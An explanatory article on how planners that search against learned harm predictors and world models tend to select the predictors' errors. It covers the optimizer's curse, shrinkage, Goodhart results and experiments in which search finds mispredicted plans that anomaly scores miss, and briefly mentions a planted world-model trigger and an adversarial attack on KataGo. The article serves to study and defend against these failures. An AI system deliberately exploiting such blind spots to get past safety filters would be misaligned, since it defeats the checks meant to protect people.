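# Planning Against Learned Harm Predictors: When Search Selects the Predictor's Errors

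## Planners, harm predictors and the errors they make

A planner is a program that chooses a machine's next action by scoring possible courses of action and keeping the best one. The score often includes a forecast of harm, such as the chance that a robot's path will end in a collision or that a chatbot's answer will help someone do damage. These forecasts are hard to express as a formula, so engineers train a model on recorded examples to make them. Such a model is called a harm predictor, and examples include robots' collision models, chatbots' safety filters and the cost estimates used in reinforcement learning.

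Harm predictors, like all learned models, make mistakes. A planner compares many plans and favours those with low predicted harm. Predicted harm can be low because the plan is safe or because the predictor underestimates its harm, so the search selects to some degree for the predictor's errors.

### A robot choosing a route

A delivery robot carrying a parcel across a business park might have a camera and a model that predicts the probability of collision from the current image and a proposed route. Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) developed a similar system, *BADGR*. They collected 42 hours of mostly random driving with a small wheeled robot, labelled collisions using its own sensors, and trained a network to predict them from an image and a sequence of steering commands. The robot then used this network to score candidate paths and reached its goal in all 25 runs of an urban test, compared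 with 5 of 25 for a robot that drove straight ahead. A newer navigation system, *DevGRU* (2026), computes a collision probability from a single depth image and adjusts the robot's upcoming target positions when the probability is high.

A plan x is a route in the robot's case, but it can also be a single action, a policy or a text. Candidate plans come from a proposal distribution q, which describes what the planner would try before ranking anything. For example, the robot might take its usual route and add random bends. Each plan has a true harm c(x), which for the robot is the probability that driving the route would end in a collision, and a predicted harm ĉ(x), which is the model's estimate of c(x). When no physical event determines the harm, as with an offensive text, c(x) is defined by the standard that the designers want the predictor to imitate, such as the verdict of a panel of human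 raters.

Operators often set a threshold b, the most predicted harm they will tolerate. If a plan's true harm exceeds b but the predictor rates it at b or below, the plan is a false acceptance. A false rejection is the refusal of a plan whose true harm is within the limit. A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and the increase can be large. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) reports a simple filter that let through only 1.1 to 1.3% of the hazards in a test set but refused 42 to 44% of the safe transitions. In the simulations of *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), a guardrail that tended to overestimate harm rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little reward.

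Suppose the delivery robot has three candidate routes, and b is 0.05:

| Route | Minutes | Predicted harm ĉ | True harm c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Car park | 7 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Loading yard | 5 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

A thin chain hangs across the entrance to the loading yard. The training data contain hardly any chains, so the predictor scores the entrance as low as open ground. The yard is a false acceptance, and the car park is a false rejection. If the predictor underrates thin obstacles in general, rather than misjudging this one by chance, then the yard lies in a blind spot, which is a region of plans where the predictor systematically underestimates harm.

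### Three ways to use the forecast

The robot could ignore speed and take the route with the least predicted harm:

x* = argmin ĉ(x)

Here x* is the chosen plan, and "argmin" means the plan at which the quantity is smallest. A robot that followed this rule strictly might never leave the depot, so most designs also give it a reward r(x) for getting the job done. One option is to subtract the predicted harm from the reward, with a weight λ that fixes the exchange rate between them:

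x* = argmax [ r(x) − λ ĉ(x) ]

Kahn and colleagues' robot worked this way, with a reward function designed so that a predicted collision outweighed everything else. The planners in *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) use the same kind of sum with the signs reversed, minimizing distance to the goal plus a small penalty for effort plus λ times a risk term.

The other option is a hard limit. The planner throws out every plan above the threshold and maximizes reward among the rest:

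x* = argmax r(x), subject to ĉ(x) ≤ b

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes an established planner of this type and notes that it treats the cost estimates as exact. The same rule appears in proposals for controlling AI agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests a separate predictor that blocks another AI's action when the estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets a conservative threshold to allow for estimation error. A safety margin helps against small errors, but it would not help the delivery robot, because the loading yard scores 0.01 and would still pass if the operators cut b in half.

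Suppose the reward is minus the number of minutes and λ is 100. Then all three rules send the robot into the loading yard. With the true harm values instead of the predicted ones, minimizing harm would pick the pavement, and the two rules that count time would pick the car park. Under the weighted sum, the size of an error matters, and underrating the yard's harm by 0.19 has the same effect as saving 19 minutes. Under the hard limit, an error matters only if it moves a plan across the threshold. Once the yard is within the limit, the rule compares it with the other permitted routes only by time.

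### How planners search

Real planners consider far more than three candidates. The simplest method is best-of-N sampling, in which the planner draws N plans independently from q, scores each one and keeps the best. Developers use it to choose among several answers from a language model, and roboticists call it random shooting. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses a version with a hard limit, which draws N answers, discards those that fail a learned safety filter, and returns the remaining answer with the highest learned reward, or nothing if none remain. N controls the search strength, meaning how far the selection moves from typical proposals towards the best-scoring ones, with no search at N = 1.

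In each round of its search, the cross-entropy method (CEM) draws a batch of plans from a Gaussian distribution, scores them, keeps an elite with the lowest predicted cost, and refits the distribution's mean and spread to that elite before drawing the next batch. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran a publicly released version that draws 300 action sequences per round, keeps 30 and repeats this for 30 rounds, making 9,000 forecasts for a single plan. After the first round, CEM no longer samples from the original q. It shifts its proposals into whatever region the model scores well, so it can move much further from ordinary plans than best-of-N can with the same number of samples.

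Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) takes an average where CEM makes a cut. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, used it to drive a one-fifth-scale car aggressively round a dirt track. The planner adds random disturbances to its current plan to get K variants, simulates each of them, and adds up a cost S_k for variant k. It then averages the variants with weights

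w_k ∝ exp(−S_k / τ)

so that cheap variants count for more. The car executes only the first action of the averaged plan, and the planner starts again from the new position, with the rest of the old plan as its starting point. The temperature τ sets the search strength. At a very high temperature all variants count about equally. As it approaches zero the cheapest variant takes all the weight, and MPPI turns into best-of-N, as Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, note. Constant replanning makes for a great deal of search: 1,200 variants of 2.5 seconds each, 40 times a second, come to about 4.8 million queries to the car's dynamics model every second.

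Reinforcement learning does the searching in advance, during training. A policy is a rule, now usually a neural network, that maps each situation to an action, and training adjusts it in many small updates so that its actions score better. If the score includes ĉ, each update pushes the policy towards behaviour that the predictor rates as harmless. (Safe reinforcement learning methods typically predict cumulative future cost and may tune λ during training.) The delivery robot would then set off without comparing routes, and its trained policy might take it through the loading yard.

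### World models and three kinds of error

To score a route before driving it, the robot needs some idea of where its commands will take it. A world model is a learned model of how the surroundings change in response to actions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, give the general form. An encoder e turns the history h_t of observations and actions into an internal state z_t = e(h_t), and the model then predicts what an action a_t will lead to, including its cost:

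p(z_{t+1}, c_t | z_t, a_t)

The planner feeds an action into the world model, gets a predicted state, and repeats this with each action in the plan. Engineers call the result a rollout. Each predicted state is an input to the next step, so an early mistake can distort everything after it. Developers can also train a policy on rollouts instead of real experience. Wang and colleagues point out that such a policy may carry the world model's biases even if it never queries the model after deployment.

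A dangerous plan can look acceptable for different reasons. The dynamics model may be wrong. For example, a robot that learned to brake on dry ground may slide further on wet ground than the rollout predicts. Or the rollout may be right and the harm estimate wrong, as when the predicted path runs into a chain and the scoring model gives chains a low harm score. Or the specification may leave the harm out. If the designers count only collisions, a route that blocks a fire exit for ten minutes gets no penalty, even if the collision predictor is flawless.

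Wrong dynamics and wrong harm estimates both make ĉ differ from c, and a planner can exploit the difference whatever its cause. If the designers omit a harm, however, it is missing from both their standard and the prediction, so ĉ can match that standard perfectly while people still get hurt. Better prediction doesn't solve this problem, and neither does a more cautious planner if it is cautious only about the listed harms.

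It can be hard to tell these cases apart after the fact. Wang and colleagues assign a failure to the earliest stage at which a safety-relevant quantity went wrong, and they warn that a collision alone does not reveal the stage. Experimenters can separate the cases more easily by holding one part fixed. Bakshi and Bose study simulated robots that plan against a reward model learned from human preferences. They ran their main tests with the simulator's true dynamics, so any exploited error had to come from the reward model. Tian and colleagues did roughly the reverse. They define cost as the distance to a goal image and compute it with the same formula for the predicted outcome and the real one, so a gap between the two must come from the predicted future. Neither experiment measures harm. A planner that overrates reward makes the same kind of mistake as one that underrates cost, but the size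 of the effect could well be different for a collision predictor.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has optimized until a model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs with changes too slight for a person to notice, but the input doesn't have to look like anything in particular. Tian and colleagues adjusted a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99. The method is to score the input, change it to raise the score, and repeat.

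A planner searches over plans in much the same way, but it looks for low predicted cost instead of the label "cat". Tian and colleagues therefore call a plan adversarial if the world model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails to do so when executed. Unlike an attacker, who wants the model to fail, the robot's owner wants the parcel to arrive.

Adversarial training is a common defence. Developers look for inputs on which the model errs, label them correctly, add them to the training data and train again, usually for several rounds. For the delivery robot, this would mean finding routes that the predictor scores as safe but that end in a crash, then training it to account for chains. World models can be trained in a similar way. Tian and colleagues cite work by Agrawal and colleagues, who fine-tuned one partly on adversarially perturbed trajectories. How much this helps a planner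 depends on whether developers find the errors that the planner would find.

### Accuracy on random plans and on the chosen plan

Developers usually test a predictor on examples that they held back from its training data. If those examples are plans drawn from q, the test estimates an average error over random plans:

E_{x∼q} |ĉ(x) − c(x)|

But the robot drives x*, not a random route. Because x* depends on ĉ, the errors that the test averages over also affect which route the robot takes.

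*CriticJEPA* (2026) writes the predicted cost as the true cost minus a term for the model's optimism. A search can lower the predicted cost by finding a better plan or one the model is more optimistic about, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. In a test with a planner that improves its plan by small gradient steps, the true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 steps and stood at 23.4 after 90. The predicted error fell throughout, and optimism nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. Bakshi and Bose found that harder search cut the true return by up to 76%, although their reward models still agreed with 75 to 97% of the held-out labels.

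Predictors unsurprisingly do badly in unfamiliar surroundings. When Kahn and colleagues moved their robot to a new area without retraining, it crashed on every trial. The delivery robot's case is odder because the business park has not changed. Only the plans have changed, because of how the planner chooses them. A predictor might therefore be accurate on nearly all the routes the robot could have taken and badly wrong about the one it takes. The question is when this happens, and how much worse it gets as the robot searches harder.

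## Why the chosen plan is more harmful than predicted

A planner can underestimate harm even when its predictor has no systematic errors. Suppose the predictor's errors are random and average zero for every route. The planner picks the route with the lowest predicted harm, and a route is more likely to have the lowest prediction if noise pushed its prediction down. On average, then, the chosen route is more harmful than predicted.

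*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. A firm that always follows the recommendation should expect to get less value than estimated, on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Similarly, when a planner chooses the plan with the lowest predicted harm, that plan will be more harmful than predicted, on average.

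### The minimum of noisy estimates

Number the candidate plans 1 to n, and write each prediction as the true harm plus an error, ĉ_i = c_i + ε_i, where every error has mean zero. (A trained network gives the same answer each time, so the randomness lies in its training data. A network trained on other recordings would have made other errors.) Let plan j be the one that is truly least harmful. Its prediction is one of the numbers that the planner compares, so the lowest prediction can't be higher than that:

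min_i ĉ_i ≤ c_j + ε_j

Averaging over the errors removes ε_j, which leaves

E[min_i (c_i + ε_i)] ≤ min_i c_i

The planner may also pick the wrong plan, and no plan is less harmful than plan j. Therefore

E[ĉ(x*)] ≤ min_i c_i ≤ E[c(x*)]

On average, the chosen plan's predicted harm is no higher than the true harm of the least harmful plan available, and its own true harm is no lower. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the same argument for maximization. The argument requires only that each error has mean zero. The errors don't have to be normal, equal or independent.

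Reinforcement learning researchers had encountered the problem earlier. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, studied Q-learning, which repeatedly takes the maximum of estimated action values. If n actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −e and e, the maximum is too high by e(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. Under the same assumptions, the minimum of n harm estimates is too low by the same average amount, which is two-thirds of e for five plans and never more than e. In Q-learning, however, each inflated estimate is used to compute the next, so the errors can accumulate. In some of their robot simulations, the learned values were too high by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

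### How large the gap gets

Suppose that every route has a true collision risk of 0.10 and that the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest prediction is then about 0.05 on average among 100 routes and about 0.023 among 10,000, but the chosen route's true risk is still 0.10. For small numbers of equally good options, Smith and Winkler give the corresponding gap between prediction and truth as 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. The gap keeps growing as options are added, but each new option adds less to it.

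A hard limit of 0.05 should keep this robot in its depot, because every route exceeds that limit and any that passes is a false acceptance. A randomly chosen route has only a 0.6% chance of scoring low enough to pass. But among 100 routes, the chance that at least one passes is 46%, and among 10,000 routes, about 62 will pass.

Real routes differ in risk, so now let the true risks vary too, around a mean of 0.10 and with a standard deviation of 0.02. The predictions spread out more, because they combine both kinds of variation. The best-looking of 100 routes has a predicted risk of about 0.029 and an expected true risk of about 0.065. The search does help, since a random route has a risk of 0.10, but it helps only half as much as the predictions suggest. (The normal distribution is an approximation here. With 10,000 routes it would put the lowest predicted risk slightly below zero.)

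The gap between prediction and truth is now 0.036, compared with 0.050 when all the routes were equally risky. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) similarly proves that when models are chosen by their scores, real differences between the candidates can only reduce the bias. How quickly the gap shrinks is easy to miscalculate. Smith and Winkler originally put it at 0.22 standard deviations for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, but raised the figure to 0.54 in a correction (2007) after finding a mistake in their simulation. Robots may often be close to the worst case, where the options are equally good. Thrun and Schwartz point out that in navigation many movements lead to places of about equal merit, whereas in a game there are often only a few good moves.

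Errors that all routes share don't contribute to the gap. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. In terms of harm, if the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too low, and the planner will then pick an option whose estimate is too low. If the errors always agree, the chance is 50%, and the chosen estimate is right on average. Fog that lowered every collision prediction by 0.03 would make the robot overconfident, but comparing more routes wouldn't increase its overconfidence.

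### Shrinkage and the Bayesian reply

The factor of one half in the example comes from a standard formula. If true harms and errors are both normal and independent of each other, then the expected true harm of a plan, given its prediction, is

E[c | ĉ] = μ + k(ĉ − μ), where k = σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_ε²)

Here μ is the average true harm, σ_c is the standard deviation of true harm across plans, and σ_ε is the standard deviation of the errors. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls each estimate towards the average. If the two standard deviations are equal, k is one half, and a prediction of 0.029 becomes 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.071, or about 0.065. If the errors are tiny, k is close to 1 and the prediction hardly changes.

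The left-hand side is a posterior mean, which combines the prediction with a prior (what one knew about such plans beforehand). Smith and Winkler proposed ranking options by their posterior means and proved that this removes the expected disappointment. A correct posterior mean is the average true harm of all plans with that prediction, so it needs no further correction when the planner picks the plan with the lowest posterior mean.

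Senn (2008) checked this with simulated drug trials in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*. In each run he generated ten drugs with noisy measurements, then looked at either a random drug or the highest-scoring one. The formula gives k = 0.2. The fitted slope was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the highest-scoring drugs, so the same correction worked for both.

Shrinkage doesn't necessarily change the robot's choice, though, because the order of the plans stays the same if k and μ are the same for every plan. With μ = 0.10 and k = 0.5, the formula raises the predicted harm of the three routes in the earlier table from 0.02 to 0.06 for the pavement, from 0.08 to 0.09 for the car park and from 0.01 to 0.055 for the loading yard, so the yard still looks safest. A robot with a limit of 0.05 would now refuse all three routes, which would keep it out of the yard. A robot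 that subtracts λ times the predicted harm would give differences in harm half as much weight as before, and would favour the fastest route even more.

Some of this correction already happens during training. A network that minimizes squared error learns to output the average harm of the training examples that it represents similarly, which is a kind of posterior mean. A well-trained predictor may therefore need little further shrinkage for plans that resemble the training data.

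### What the correction needs to know

Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy by asking "where do you get these pdf's?", meaning the probability distributions that describe the true values and the errors. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on online experiments at Meta, also warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after selection. A 2026 paper with the same title found in simulations that shrinkage removed the bias whatever threshold the experimenters used to select results. But those simulations drew the true effects from the same prior that the correction assumed.

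Senn shows how much the posterior mean can depend on the prior. In one of his examples, a drug scores 3 while the others average 1. If the drugs are unrelated, the posterior mean is 2. If there are 99 other drugs and the prior treats all of them as essentially the same compound, it is about 1. A statistician can't work out which prior is right from the measurement of a single drug. Routes also come in related groups. Every route into the loading yard passes the same chain, so it is a mistake to shrink the score of one of these routes towards the average for the whole business park.

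The error model can also fail. If engineers estimate the standard deviation of 0.02 from ordinary routes, the yard's error of 0.19 is more than nine standard deviations, which would almost never occur under a normal distribution. Search makes such errors more likely to affect the chosen plan. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that aggressive optimization moves decisions away from the region where the estimates are reliable, which leaves larger errors to exploit. A correction that works for typical plans may therefore be far too small for the chosen one.

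Ordinary checks don't establish whether the model is good enough. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examined how researchers justify evaluating decisions with the same models that recommended them. It found that accuracy, stability, calibration and a separate evaluation model trained on held-out data could each fail to rule out spurious gains, even with data from a randomized trial. The Bayesian reply is mathematically correct, but for a harm predictor it requires the prior and error model to be right for the unusual plans that a search finds, and engineers have the least data about those plans.

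### Disappointment and damage

So far the planner has mostly been overconfident, which doesn't necessarily mean it has chosen badly. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, explains that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate and that the decision itself may be sensible. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the bias in a winner's estimated value from regret over the choice, and shows that the best correction depends on which of them the decision-maker cares about.

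For harm predictors, disappointment means that the chosen plan is more harmful than predicted, or c(x*) > ĉ(x*). Damage means that it is more harmful than a random draw from the proposal distribution:

E[c(x*)] > E_{x∼q}[c(x)]

In both cases, the robot's chosen route was riskier than predicted. It was still no worse than a random route when all routes had a risk of 0.10, and better than one when the risks varied. If the prediction errors are independent and normal with equal variance, k is never negative, so choosing a route with lower predicted harm can't raise the expected harm.

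This changes if the errors depend on the harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the normal case for a goal that someone maximizes through an imperfect measure. Translated to harm, with κ for the covariance between true harm and error, the slope becomes

k = (σ_c² + κ) / (σ_c² + σ_ε² + 2κ)

It turns negative if κ is below −σ_c², which means the predictor underrates harmful plans by so much that they look safer than harmless ones. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.02 for true risks and 0.03 for errors, and the correlation between the two is −0.8. The safest-looking of 100 routes then has a predicted risk of about 0.054 and an expected true risk of 0.111, compared with 0.10 for a random route. Developers should notice a predictor this bad, because its scores on random plans would fall as the harm rose.

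Unequal errors are harder to notice. Suppose 90% of the candidate routes are paved, with a true risk of 0.08 and an error standard deviation of 0.01. The other 10% cross a building site. They have a true risk of 0.15, and because the training data contain few building sites, the error standard deviation is 0.04. The errors average zero on both kinds of route, and across random routes the correlation between predicted and true risk is 0.80. This is what happens as the robot compares more of them:

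| Routes compared | Chance of picking the building site | Expected true risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.087 |
| 10 | 2% | 0.081 |
| 100 | 9% | 0.086 |
| 1,000 | 42% | 0.109 |
| 10,000 | 96% | 0.147 |

Searching over a few candidate routes helps, because the predictor usually rates building-site routes as risky as they are. With thousands of candidates, some building-site route almost always gets a lower predicted risk than any paved route can. With 10,000, the robot nearly always takes a building-site route, with a predicted risk of about 0.02. Shrinkage would prevent this if the engineers knew that the predictor is less reliable on building sites and corrected its predictions there more strongly.

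Heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, can also spoil a search. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the errors are independent of the true value and have much heavier tails, then selecting for ever higher scores eventually gives results no better than average, because an extreme score is almost always due to an extreme error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, similarly find that for a bounded goal, stronger selection first improves the result and then returns it to the level of a random choice. In both cases the search eventually gains nothing, but the chosen plan is no more harmful on average than a random one.

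Repeated selection can make results worse when the error stays the same. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated 50 firms, half of them highly skilled, and replaced the worst-performing 10% in every period. When luck was heavy-tailed and each firm kept its luck for life, the share of highly skilled firms rose and then fell back towards one half, but it kept rising if firms drew new luck in every period. A harm predictor's error is more like lifelong luck, because scoring a route again with the same network repeats the error.

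How far these results apply depends on the kind of score. A predicted probability can't go below zero, so the predictor can't underrate a risk of 0.20 by more than 0.20. Learned costs and rewards often have no such limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for language and found that the models' scores were mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

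The worst results combine heavy tails with errors that depend on the harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors have mean zero and the same variance at every level of the true goal, but extreme errors are more common for worse options. As selection gets stronger, the expected result worsens without limit. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors accompany low true values, and selection drives the true goal to its minimum. The goal reaches that minimum faster when the tails are lighter, so thin tails aren't reassuring if the errors favour the wrong plans.

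Whether a search helps also depends on what the robot would have done without it. Bakshi and Bose started from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour and let the planner try random changes to the policy's plans. On most tasks the changes lowered true return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and selection with the learned reward model recovered only part of that loss. On a window-opening task, the changes lowered true return by only 0.33 and selection raised it by 0.7 to 1.0, so the robot did better with the search than without it.

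## When a search without an attacker acts like an attack

Implicit adversarial search is a search that finds a predictor's errors as a by-product of optimizing the predictor's score. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney et al., 2019) compares optimizing a plan against a learned model to an adversarial attack, which alters a classifier's input to get a desired output. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a term coined by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies the same idea to powerful AI systems, which could exploit the errors in a score without malice.

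In a blind spot, neighbouring plans share the predictor's error. If one route into the loading yard scores well, the others will too, so a search that keeps its best candidates and draws more like them can move into the yard and stay there. CEM would gain little from random errors that were independent between neighbouring plans. The version that Tian and colleagues tested returns the mean of its final distribution, which is a new plan with its own error, so the lucky errors of individual candidates would not carry over to it.

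A deliberate attack requires someone who wants the failure. In *When the World Lies* (2026), for example, an attacker plants a hidden trigger in a world model to change the costs that a CEM planner uses to rank plans. Tampering means changing the predictor or what it sees, for example by covering the robot's camera. In implicit adversarial search, the predictor is intact and works as trained, and the planner only chooses which plans to feed it. Locking down the predictor's code and weights would therefore stop an intruder from altering them, but the robot's own planner could still select plans that the predictor misjudges.

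### Four premises

The argument that such a search leads to harm has four premises:

1. The predictor underrates some harmful plans.
2. The search can reach them.
3. They outrank the safe plans.
4. Nothing else in the agent corrects for this.

If all four hold, the agent carries out a plan that is more harmful than predicted. But each of them can fail.

Most engineers would agree that learned predictors underrate some harms. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that an optimistic world model may predict harmless outcomes for unsafe actions, so that a safety filter built on it intervenes too late. Even very capable models can have weaknesses. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an attack on KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in which an opponent trained with less than 14% of KataGo's computing power won 97% of games.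 However, if developers train a predictor to err on the side of caution, it can make many errors but underrate few harms. In a small enough domain, such as noughts and crosses, they can ensure that it makes no errors.

The search also has to reach the plans whose harm the predictor underrates. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes how this can happen when a safety policy is trained inside a world model. The policy tries actions that the recorded data hardly cover, the model hallucinates what follows, and the policy can exploit the error and overestimate its own safety. Designers could keep the search close to familiar plans. A delivery robot that chose only among last month's routes would never enter the yard unless one of those routes went through it. However, it would also never find a better route, and *Goodhart's Curse* adds that a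 strong search may single out any flaw in how the designers drew the boundary around familiar plans.

Even a large error in a reachable plan may not matter, because the planner acts on the ranking. Suppose the predictor gave the loading yard a risk of 0.03 instead of 0.01. The true risk is still 0.20, but a robot that only minimized predicted harm would now take the pavement, at 0.02. (A robot that also counted minutes would still choose the yard.) *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds its definition on rankings. A world model is exploitable if it reverses the order of two policies, π and π′:

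J(π) > J(π′), but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

J is the total reward that a policy would earn on average in reality, and Ĵ is what it would earn if the model were right. Harm can enter as negative reward. Reversals are very hard to avoid. If policies may change from one time step to the next, a model reverses at least one pair of policies unless its ranking of all policies exactly matches their true ranking. (The theorem sets aside cases in which all policies are equally good, in reality or according to the model.) For policies that stay fixed over time, the paper proves that reversals are essentially unavoidable on large policy sets. A reversal occurs if a small change to some policy in the set raises its reward in the model and lowers it in reality.

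These theorems don't prove that the top-ranked plan is affected, because the reversed pair could be two mediocre policies that no planner would pick. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of exploitation can't occur.

As for the last premise, many designs include a correction. For instance, the safety filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) detects imagined futures that are unreliable because they lie outside the training data. Wang and colleagues point out that if a model's forecast is marked as unreliable and the planner treats it as certain anyway, the planner is at fault. However, the correction is usually an estimate too, and *Goodhart's Curse* argues that a wide search will then favour plans about which the system is wrongly confident.

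The argument is valid, but whether its premises are all true at once depends on the predictor, the planner and the task, so finding out takes experiments.

### Plans that get worse with more planning

Tian and colleagues ran such an experiment on world models that other researchers had released. The models predict a compact code for the next camera image instead of the image itself. In the Wall task, a simulated agent must pass through a door between two rooms to reach a goal. The experimenters ran the released CEM planner for its usual 30 iterations and, after each one, executed its current plan from the same starting position.

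On 148 Wall problems, the success rate of a planner using the world model DINO-WM peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations and fell to 0.39 after 30. When the planner ran for 60 iterations, it ended at 0.28. The model's predicted cost kept falling during the 30 iterations, while the true cost rose after iteration 11. With another model, LeWM, the decline was much smaller. Success fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, which, like Wall, involves getting through a door.

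A success rate can hide losses, because the planner may solve new problems while it loses old ones. Tian and colleagues therefore define the adversarial rate of a planner:

adversarial rate = (problems solved at some iteration but failed by the final plan) / (problems solved at some iteration)

On Wall, CEM found a successful plan at some point for 122 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52%. The experimenters measured this rate for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. The last two columns of the table show how often the final plan succeeded, first with the planner alone and then with a repair called the round-trip check.

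| Task | Planner | World model | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Reacher | CEM | LeWM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Cube | CEM | LeWM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
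| PushT | CEM | LeWM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | CEM | LeWM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| PushT | CEM | JEPA-WM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| PushT | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The adversarial rate probably overstates the problem somewhat. The planner has 30 chances to solve a problem and only one to keep it solved, so a plan that alternated between narrowly succeeding and narrowly failing would produce a positive rate even if the search had no tendency to find errors. The fall in the success rate on Wall is harder to dismiss. Stopping the search at an iteration chosen on separate problems also gave a success rate of 0.56, so the peak did not come from picking a lucky iteration.

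The six low rates matter as much as the seven high ones. DINO-WM with CEM lost none of the 46 problems it solved on PushT and none of the 50 on PointMaze, though with so few problems the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The same type of world model with the same planner had a loss rate of 52% on Wall. The planner didn't correct for errors on any of these tasks, so one of the first three premises must have failed on PushT and PointMaze. Either the model had no serious blind spots there, or the search didn't reach them, or good plans still scored better.

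Tian and colleagues found the cause for Wall, where the rates were highest. In the released training data, one unit of action moves the agent two units in the images but one unit in the stored positions. The model learned both, so it predicts half the true change in position for each action. The failing plans exploit this error with actions that are too large. When the experimenters fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, CEM's adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5% and its success rose from 0.39 to 0.82.

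The worst case in the study came from a data error that engineers could fix once they knew about it, which weakens any claim that search must ruin a planner. But the model's validation loss was normal, so the standard test did not reveal the error, while the planner found it within a few dozen iterations.

The experimenters also measured how the search came to depend on the error. They executed 50 candidates from a single iteration and compared the predicted and true costs. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates was a real difference in true cost at iteration 10, but 44% was at iteration 20. This share plays the same role as the factor k in the shrinkage formula, which suggests why it falls. As CEM narrows its distribution, the remaining candidates probably differ less in true quality, while the model's errors about them don't shrink as fast, so the selection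 depends more on error.

### Why the forecast doesn't give the bad plan away

Checking whether the model's forecast looks odd did not reliably catch the bad plans in tests by Tian and colleagues. They tried several such scores on problems that CEM had already solved, where each later plan either still worked or had turned bad. They report the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The predicted cost got 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the final predicted state to the nearest training example got 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other novelty scores got 0.56 and 0.63.

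These scores fail because they measure the predicted outcome, which the planner has already optimized. The search adjusts the actions until the predicted future ends at the goal, whether or not the actions would really lead there. In a failing plan on Wall, the model predicts that the agent reaches the goal, but the agent ends up on the wrong side of the wall. The predicted ending was as close to the training data as a real image would be for all but one of the failing plans on Wall and for 95% of those on Cube.

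Looking at the actions helps a little more. On Wall, where many failing plans use oversized actions, two scores based on action size reached 0.61 and 0.63, and clipping every action to the range of the training data lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. On Cube, only 3% of actions were out of range, and clipping left the rate at 16%. The failing plans there mostly combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts.

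The round-trip check tests whether the planned actions fit the forecast. A second, much smaller network takes two consecutive states from the rollout and estimates what action would lead from the first to the second. If the estimate differs from the planned action, the plan fails the check.

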